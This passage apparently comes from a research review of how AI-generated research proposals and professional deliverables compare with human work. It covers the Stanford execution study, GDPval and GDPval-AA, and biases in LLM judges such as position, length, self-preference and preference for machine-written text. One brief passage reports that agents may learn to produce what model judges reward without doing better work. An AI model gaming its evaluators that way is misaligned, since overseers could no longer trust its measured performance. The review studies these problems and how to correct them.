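| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
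| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI proposals scored higher than the human proposals on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than the human proposals' scores did, and this difference was significant on every measure.

The study shows that the AI's lead disappeared after execution, but it can't establish that the human ideas were better. When each project was counted once, none of the human leads after execution was statistically significant. Three of the four were significant when the researchers treated all 181 reviews as independent, but the four or five reviews of each project depend on the same experimental results.

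Some of the drop may come from which proposals the researchers happened to carry out. The 24 AI proposals they carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI proposals in 2024. The 19 human ones had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human proposals. Unusually high scores are often partly due to generous reviewers, and tend to fall when new reviewers take over. If both groups had returned to their 2024 averages, this would explain up to 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference in effectiveness, but only about 0.1 points of the 1.04-point difference in novelty.

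Careless work on the AI proposals is a less likely explanation, because reviewers gave the two groups almost the same scores for code quality and for how faithfully the project followed the proposal. But the people with AI proposals spent less time on them, 94 hours compared with 113 for the other group.

### What the proposals didn't reveal

Someone reviewing a proposal has to guess how the experiments will turn out. One reviewer said an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Once the ideas had been carried out, reviewers could see the results. One gave a low score to an AI idea for making chatbots more empathetic because it barely improved on a basic prompt for empathy.

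The 2024 reviewers also seem to have given feasibility little weight. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility.

One AI proposal called for ratings by native speakers and cultural experts, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The person who carried it out used a language model instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. The same kind of substitution happened in six AI projects and no human ones. Leaving out these six didn't change the findings, so they explain only a small part of the drop.

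Reviewers of the finished projects also raised problems that had rarely come up before, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, unusual metrics and heavy computing requirements. A careful reader could have spotted some of these in the proposal. But a reader usually can't tell from a description of a new prompting method whether it beats a simple one.

The scores before execution mostly correlated only weakly with the scores afterwards. For the AI proposals' excitement scores, the correlation was moderately negative, but 24 projects are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that.

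*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct test of this kind of foresight, in which experts predicted which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. In NLP, they were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. A language model trained for the task, with access to related papers, was right 64.4% of the time. Experts may still be good at judging whether a question is worth asking, which benchmark results don't measure.

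### Two plans for the same question

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI plans in 60 pairs. Both plans in a pair addressed the same research question in the same format. Three graduate students with reviewing experience judged each pair, and the majority decided. The AI plan won 25 times, lost 25 and tied 10.

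The AI plans had a 50% win rate against the human plans, counting ties as half a win, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 62%. They came from Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model that Wang and colleagues had trained on proposals reconstructed from earlier papers.

The human plans and the research questions both came from published papers. This could favour the human plans in the same way as TripTailor's requests favour the real trips, although the researchers tried to keep each paper's key ideas out of its question. The experiments in the human plans had also already produced publishable results, a strength the judges couldn't see. The researchers carried out only two of the AI plans. Both gave improvements, but two projects are too few to show whether the AI plans would usually work as well as the published ones.

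*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) used ratings to compare human and AI plans for the same eight projects. For every project, a human researcher and three AI models from mid-2025 each wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four senior researchers scored the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

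The human plans averaged 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51, but the human plan scored higher than the AI average in five of the eight projects. The averages were nearly equal partly because one human plan scored only 2.4. Eight projects are too few to show whether humans or AI agents plan better.

The blinding was also weaker than in the Stanford study. Liu and colleagues used a language model only to correct the grammar and spelling of the human plans. The reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. They took round-number timelines and a lack of citations as signs of AI, and specific references and insider jargon as signs of a person. A full rewrite could hide the jargon, but specific references and realistic timelines help make a plan good, so removing them would distort the comparison.

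### Newer models

Experts much prefer newer models' plans to those of older models. *Ideation Arena*, by Chen and colleagues, gave GPT-5.1 an Elo rating 464 points above GPT-4o's. By the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer GPT-5.1's proposal about 94% of the time, counting ties as half a win. But the leaderboard includes no human proposals, so it can't show how close GPT-5.1's proposals come to a researcher's.

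The most recent comparison with human work is less favourable to AI than the 2024 study was. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals from six models and 96 papers that researchers published in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers averaged 49. The gap was 4 points for presentation but 20 points for expected success.

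The human side now consists of published research, whereas most of the Stanford writers had come up with an idea within ten days, so this result doesn't mean that models have got worse since 2024. The comparison was also only partly blind, because reviewers labelled the AI proposals as AI-written in 86% of reviews and the human papers as AI-written in 39%.

The six models also don't include the strongest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The best of the six, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 47 overall, close to the papers' score. It scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but 9 points lower on expected success. Each model had only 32 reviews, so small gaps like these are uncertain.

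No one appears to have repeated the Stanford execution study with the leading models of 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) reports a very small test with its research agent, Co-Scientist. The scientist Gary Peltz asked it to suggest three existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, and chose two himself. When his lab tested all five on human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs worked and neither of his did. Chance alone would put both effective drugs among the agent's three 30% of the time. The result is encouraging for AI, but the test is far too small to offset the Stanford findings.

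### The cost of finding out

Experts often disagree about plans that nobody has carried out. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and checked how often the halves agreed on which proposals were among the best and which among the worst. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement on the same measure was 71.9% for papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, where reviewers could see results.

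Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found even lower agreement, 53%, among AI safety researchers who scored model-written proposals. Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers had discussed their disagreements and felt strongly confident. Keeping only pairs with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale helped raise it to 77%, but this leaves out the close cases.

With 53% agreement, a system whose plans were always better would win only about 62% of comparisons judged by a single expert, according to the formula used earlier for GDPval's graders.

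More reviewers would reduce this noise, but they wouldn't correct a mistake that most of them make. In the Stanford studies, reviewers as a group expected better results from the AI ideas than the experiments produced. A preference between two untested plans can show which one experts would rather fund or try first, but it is much weaker evidence about which one will work.

Testing the plans is expensive. At the study's rates of pay, the 43 projects and their reviews cost about $123,000, not counting computing, while the 298 reviews of untested proposals cost about $7,500. Even so, 43 projects were too few to confirm the reversal. If the real gap in overall score is the 0.56 points that Si and colleagues measured, and project scores vary about as much as the proposal scores did, a study would need about 78 projects per group, or some 16,000 hours of work, to have an 80% chance of detecting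 the gap. The models that wrote the proposals would be out of date by the time such a study was finished.

AI agents could lower the cost by running the experiments themselves, but the results then depend partly on which agent runs them. In one experiment in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed improvements to a training method. It successfully ran 84% of its own ideas, while GPT-5 ran only 42% of the same ideas. Unless several agents tried each plan, it would be hard to tell a bad idea from a good one that the agent couldn't implement.

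Researchers are also training models to predict results before anyone runs an experiment. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models trained on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. The earlier system that outdid the NLP experts was right 63.6% of the time on new, unpublished ideas. Such predictions could help researchers decide which plans to test first.

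## What goes wrong when models do the judging

An expert takes more than an hour to make each GDPval comparison, so many researchers use an LLM judge instead. A model can compare thousands of deliverables a day cheaply. But its preferences differ from an expert's, and some of these differences can raise or lower an agent's win rate against people.

### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues built a grader on GPT-5 that, like the experts, compares an agent's deliverable with the professional's. It agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

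The gap looks small partly because experts make mistakes too, and by the earlier calculation pick the better output only 82.2% of the time. If the grader picks it with probability g and makes its mistakes independently, it agrees with an expert with probability

0.822g + 0.178(1 − g)

Setting this to 65.7% gives a g of about 74%, so the grader is about eight points less accurate than an expert.

An agreement rate also doesn't show which way the errors go. Two experts from the same pool are equally likely to be the one more generous to the agent, so their disagreements cancel out on average, but a model judge could make most of its errors in the agent's favour. With 65.7% agreement, the agent's win rate under the model's judgments could match its win rate under the experts' or differ from it by up to 34 points.

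The grader, itself an OpenAI model, agreed less with experts about outputs from strong OpenAI models. Some of that drop is expected, because experts also agree less with each other about strong models' work. But the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other when the outputs were from other companies' models, so harder comparisons probably don't explain the whole drop. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute it to self-preference. To confirm that, they would need to show that the grader's errors favoured OpenAI's models.

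The grader also can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks. It has no internet access, runs only Python code and struggles with sounds other than speech. It lacks some of the fonts that professionals used, so it may see a worse layout than they intended.

### Three judges from three developers

Some researchers now use several judges from different developers. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) used a language model to improve an agent's supporting software, such as its prompts and tools, and tested the result on 185 GDPval tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B compared the agent's deliverable with the professional's. Each judge saw the pair in both orders, and the majority decided.

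The agent's win rate rose from 48.8% to 52.3%, and to 51.7% when the researchers repeated the whole procedure. The 95% confidence interval for the first gain is 1.8 to 6.9 points, so the new software probably helped. But the interval for the 52.3% win rate is about 45% to 60%, so the result doesn't show that the agent is better than the professionals.

A majority vote helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 74% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 83% of the time:

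0.74³ + 3 × 0.74² × 0.26 = 0.83

That would match a single expert. Combining judges helps much less when they make the same mistakes, and Xia and colleagues don't report how often their panel agreed with experts. They also report 204 comparisons per judge, but judging 185 tasks in both orders would take 370, so it is unclear how many pairs the judges saw in both orders.

*Joules-to-GDP* compared three candidate judges, which agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of verdicts. In a small check against human experts, the judge used for the main results agreed with them on 23 of 32 verdicts (72%). The 95% interval is about 55% to 84%, so this judge could be much worse than OpenAI's grader or somewhat better.

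Agents may also learn to produce what model judges reward, even if their work is no better. Xia and colleagues accept that this could have raised their software's score, but they point to a gain of 4.3 points on engineering tasks, which a simulator scores. They developed the software for those tasks separately, so the gain shows that their method can produce real improvements, but not that the office version did.

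### Rankings without a human reference

GDPval-AA, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses OpenAI's 220 public tasks but compares models with each other. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge at first. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the current judges as GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. One of these models judges each match, with the submissions randomly labelled A and B. Artificial Analysis counts a tie as half a win and fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the results.

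Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance. A nine-point lead means judges would prefer the leader's work about 51% of the time.

The June 2026 version put the professionals' deliverables at about 1,000 points, according to *GDPval-AA v2* on the reference site systems-analysis.ru. The scale now uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as its reference point, at 1,600, so the ratings imply only that Opus 5.5 should beat that model about 82% of the time. They don't show whether DeepSeek's work is better or worse than a person's.

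Comparisons between models can also hide faults that all the models share. Suppose every model's booking guide for the Hawaiian golf club leaves out what happens when a guest cancels. No model would lose points for this, but a grader who also saw the concierge's version would probably notice the omission.

Dropping the human work makes it easier to tell strong models apart, and any preference for machine-written text largely cancels out because both sides are machine-written. The professionals' deliverables come with the public tasks, so Artificial Analysis could add them as another contestant and keep these advantages.

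*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists official GDPval-AA ratings beside its own estimates, which were calibrated using two models with known ratings. The researchers' own model, WorkPilot-27B, scored 1,612, which is 12 points more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and corresponds to winning about 52% of matches. But the estimate came from one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while the official ratings came from a panel of three, so a slight difference in how the judges pick winners could account for the whole lead.

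### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it favours an output because of where it appears in the pair. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, to get pairs of similar quality, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, favoured whichever answer came first on 30%, and favoured whichever came second on 5%. An early version of Claude favoured whichever came first on 75%.

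Those models are old, and near-identical answers are the hardest case, but the problem has persisted in later models. In 2025, Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their experiment partly because of strong position bias.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it doesn't show which plan was better in the tied pairs. Suppose an agent deserves to win 80% of its comparisons, and the judge picks whatever comes first in 30% of them. After swapping, the agent has 56% wins, 30% ties and 14% losses. Its win rate is 56% if ties count as losses, 71% if they count as half-wins, and 86% if they count as wins. Counting ties as half-wins moves the win rate towards 50%, which makes a strong agent look weaker and a weak one look stronger.

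GDPval-AA assigns labels at random, which requires only one verdict per match. The order bias averages out over many matches, but it may still affect any single verdict.

### Length and appearance

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether judges reward padding. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded copy above the original. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

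Longer answers can win even without such crude repetition. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer more briefly or at greater length, and compared the results with its ordinary answers. The win rate was 22.9% for the brief answers and 64.3% for the long ones. Some of the brief answers may have been worse, but a test of ability shouldn't depend so much on one instruction about length.

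Their remedy is to estimate how much length contributes to each verdict and then remove that part. In simplified form, the model is

log-odds of winning = difference in quality + b × difference in length

where the data determine b. Researchers then calculate the win rate as if both answers had the same length. For example, a raw win rate of 65% corresponds to log-odds of 0.62. If length accounts for 0.40 of that, 0.22 remains, and the corrected win rate is about 55%. In the experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, the correction narrowed the range from 22.9%–64.3% to 41.9%–51.6%.

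Correcting for length removes the advantage of useful detail along with that of padding. If an agent's travel plan is longer because it includes train times, part of its advantage is deserved. The correction also works poorly when one side's plans are nearly always longer. The AI research proposals in the Stanford study were about 30% longer than the human ones on average, and if the two groups' lengths had not overlapped at all, nobody could have separated the effect of length from the effect of authorship. It's also unclear what length means for a spreadsheet or a floor plan.

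Appearance is harder to correct for, because a professional document should look good. The judges in GDPval-AA receive each document as text and as images, so they can consider the layout. Artificial Analysis has judges in another of its benchmarks, AA-Briefcase, compare the quality of the analysis and the presentation separately, and it checks the facts of the task against a rubric. Readers can then see whether a model is ahead because of its analysis or its slides. But attractive slides may still lead a judge to rate the analysis too highly.

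### Self-preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which summaries were better and which it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time. After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own writing, their accuracy rose above 90%. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

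This suggests that recognition contributes to self-preference, although a model can prefer its own text without recognizing it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges gave higher ratings to text that was more predictable to them, whether or not they had written it. A model's own output is usually predictable to it, so familiarity could also produce self-preference. Removing names from files wouldn't help in either case.

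A strong model may also prefer its own work because that work is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tests this on maths, factual questions and code, where a program or an answer key can show which output is right. Stronger models were often right to prefer their own answers. The preference was harmful when the judge's own answer was wrong and the judge still chose it. This harmful preference is also the kind that matters in Epoch AI's finding, where the human work was better.

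Panels dilute self-preference. If one of three judges gives its own family an extra 15 points of win rate, and each judge handles a third of the matches, the family gains only five points overall. The remaining bias still favors developers with a judge on the panel. On GDPval-AA, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have a related judge, while Meta, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and DeepSeek have none. Meta and Moonshot still hold second and third place, so the effect can't be overwhelming. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone judges tasks with audio or video, so the panel doesn't dilute any self-preference on those tasks.

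Artificial Analysis reports only minimal bias towards judges' own model families in another of its panels, which grades legal work. Those judges decide whether a document meets specific rubric items. The GDPval-AA judges decide which of two documents is better, which leaves more room for taste, so the result may not apply there.

### Machine-written text against human work

A mixed panel can't remove a bias that all its members share. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models generally prefer machine-written text. They gave the models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked them to choose between the items. They also gave 13 people the same task to check whether the machine's text was simply better. The table shows how often each group chose the item described by GPT-4.

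| Item | Models | People | Win rate of an evenly matched agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 94% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 69% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 63% |

The last column applies the Bradley-Terry model to these results. For papers, 78% corresponds to log-odds of 1.27 and 61% to log-odds of 0.45, so the models have an extra preference of about 0.82 for the machine's text. If an agent's work were as good as a professional's and the judge had this extra preference, the agent would win 69% of the time, which could be mistaken for evidence that AI had overtaken experts. The figure for products is extreme, and 13 people are too few to represent readers in general, but even the film result would be large enough to mislead.

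It is less clear whether current judges favor machine-written text when they compare professional deliverables. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1,531 on GDPval-AA, where human work is set at about 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru. By the Elo formula, it should beat professionals about 95% of the time. Experts had earlier rated its work at least as good as the professionals' in 84.9% of comparisons, even counting ties as successes. A preference for machine-written text could explain the gap. But model judges may also be more consistent than experts, and a rating based mostly on matches between models may not predict results against people.

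The results from *RRSI* suggest that its panel did not strongly prefer machine-written work. The panel gave Claude Opus 4.8 a win rate of 48.8% before the researchers improved its software, while experts had found the older Opus 4.7 at least as good as professionals 80.3% of the time. The two tests differed in their tie rules, tasks and agent software, but a panel with a strong preference should still have produced a much higher figure than 48.8%.

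In *Joules-to-GDP*, the judge compared the work of an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, with that of professionals who had worked alone and professionals who had used AI. GLM 5.2 won or tied about half as often against the professionals who had used AI. The paper concludes that professionals do better work with AI. That is plausible, but if the judge is biased toward machine-written text, the bias would have put those who worked alone at a greater disadvantage. Having experts grade both groups' work would show how much of the difference came from quality.

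The most direct remedy is to have one model rewrite both texts in the same style, as the Stanford researchers did with their research proposals. This works for plans written in prose, but it can change the content, and rewriting a floor plan or a financial model this way would mean redoing part of the work.

### Is it safer to score each output alone?

If comparison draws attention to superficial differences, a judge might do better by scoring one output at a time. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with four open models as judges. In their first experiment, GPT-4 wrote answers that followed three formatting instructions, as a program confirmed. The researchers then made a second version of each answer that was more assertive, wordier or more flattering but still followed the instructions. The judges had to assess only the formatting, so the right verdict was always a tie.

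The judges gave both versions the same score 85% to 93% of the time when they scored them separately. When they compared the two, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time and otherwise picked a winner, even though neither was better.

In the second experiment, the researchers took pairs of ordinary chatbot answers and rewrote the one that the judge had liked less. A verdict flipped if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer, and the type of change hardly mattered:

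| Change to the losing answer | Comparisons flipped | Separate scores flipped |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

A flip in the second experiment isn't always an error, because the model that rewrote the answer may also have improved it. The researchers say they measured changes in the verdict, not its accuracy. A judge that gives nearly everything a 6 out of 7 would have a very low flip rate but be useless for choosing between two good plans.

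*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured judges' accuracy by comparing their choices with people's. It used 319 trick pairs, in which one answer looks good but doesn't do what the user asked, and 1,131 human judgements of ordinary pairs.

| Judge | Trick pairs: scored separately | Trick pairs: compared | Ordinary pairs: scored separately | Ordinary pairs: compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
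| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Separate scoring was more accurate on the trick pairs, and comparison was more accurate on the ordinary ones. The advantage of separate scoring shrank as the judges improved. With separate scoring, GPT-4o judged only six more of the 319 trick pairs correctly, while comparison made it 17 points more accurate on ordinary pairs. TripScore's test of a newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on travel plans also favoured comparison.

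Comparisons between agents and people probably include both ordinary pairs, such as two sound reports of slightly different quality, and pairs that are close to trick pairs, such as those where one report is polished but its main finding is false. So it makes sense to check separately for errors that would make the work unusable, and then compare the remaining work.

Jeong and colleagues also looked at 100 trick pairs that a judge got wrong after writing out its reasoning. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the bad answer's weakness but chose that answer anyway. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge assess each answer separately, then use both assessments to decide. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the trick pairs from 36% to 54%. For GPT-4o, the net gain was one trick pair and one ordinary judgement, so PREPAIR may do little for the stronger judges that researchers use now.

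### Cycles, and the choice of baseline

Sometimes a judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B's judgments were inconsistent on about 15% of sets of three answers, either because they formed such a cycle or because they included ties that conflicted with its other judgments.

Random mistakes alone could produce a rate this high. Suppose that three answers have a true order and the judge gets each pair right with probability p. It produces a cycle with probability

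p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

A judge that is right 82% of the time produces cycles, in which plan A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, about 15% of the time, and a judge that guesses produces them 25% of the time. Researchers therefore have to repeat the comparisons to see whether the same cycle comes back, which would suggest a stable preference.

A panel can produce a cycle even if every judge on it is consistent. Suppose that three judges rank the concierge's booking guide and two agents' versions, X and Y:

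| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Concierge | Y |
| 2 | Concierge | Y | X |
| 3 | Y | X | Concierge |

The panel prefers X to the concierge, the concierge to Y, and Y to X, each by two votes to one. A benchmark that compares agents only with the concierge's guide would rank X far above Y, even though the same panel prefers Y when it compares the two agents directly.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models' rankings changed with the baseline because the judge's preferences didn't form a consistent order. When they compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, the correlation with *Chatbot Arena*'s human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. The gain is small, and the number of comparisons grows quickly, since 20 models make 190 pairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' result with o3 shows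 that a baseline can also distort a ranking by being too strong.

The equivalent remedy for a human baseline is to collect work from several professionals for each task. This would make the result depend less on one person's style or bad day and show how often one professional beats another. At an average of 9.5 hours per task, a second set of deliverables for GDPval's public tasks would take about 2,100 hours. Researchers would also have to decide whether those professionals may use AI, a choice that changed GLM 5.2's results by a factor of two. If judges share a preference for machine-written text, more human references won't remove it.

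### Correcting a judge with expert verdicts

Researchers can measure a judge's overall bias by having experts grade a random sample of the same comparisons:

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on everything + (experts' win rate on the sample − judge's win rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge gives an agent a 60% win rate over 1,000 comparisons. On a random 100 of these, the agent wins 62% according to the judge but 50% according to experts. Subtracting this 12-point gap from the original 60% gives a corrected win rate of 48%. This correction removes the average effect of all the judge's biases, including those nobody has identified.

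But the size of the sample limits the correction's precision. If the judge and the experts disagree on 34% of comparisons, as in GDPval, the corrected win rate has a standard error of about 6 points. The experts' 100 verdicts alone have a standard error of 5 points, so the researchers would do better to ignore the judge. With a win rate near 50% and no ties, this simple correction helps only if the judge agrees with experts more than 75% of the time. A version that gives the judge less weight can help below that level, but at 65.7% agreement it would reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by only about 10%.

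The correction also depends on the experts being right. If they favour attractive documents or miss the wrong number in a spreadsheet, the corrected judge will reproduce their errors on average. The correction applies only to the judge and the kind of agent in the sample, so each new judge, or agent with a different style, would need new expert verdicts. GDPval-AA, for example, has gone from one judge to a panel of three in less than a year.
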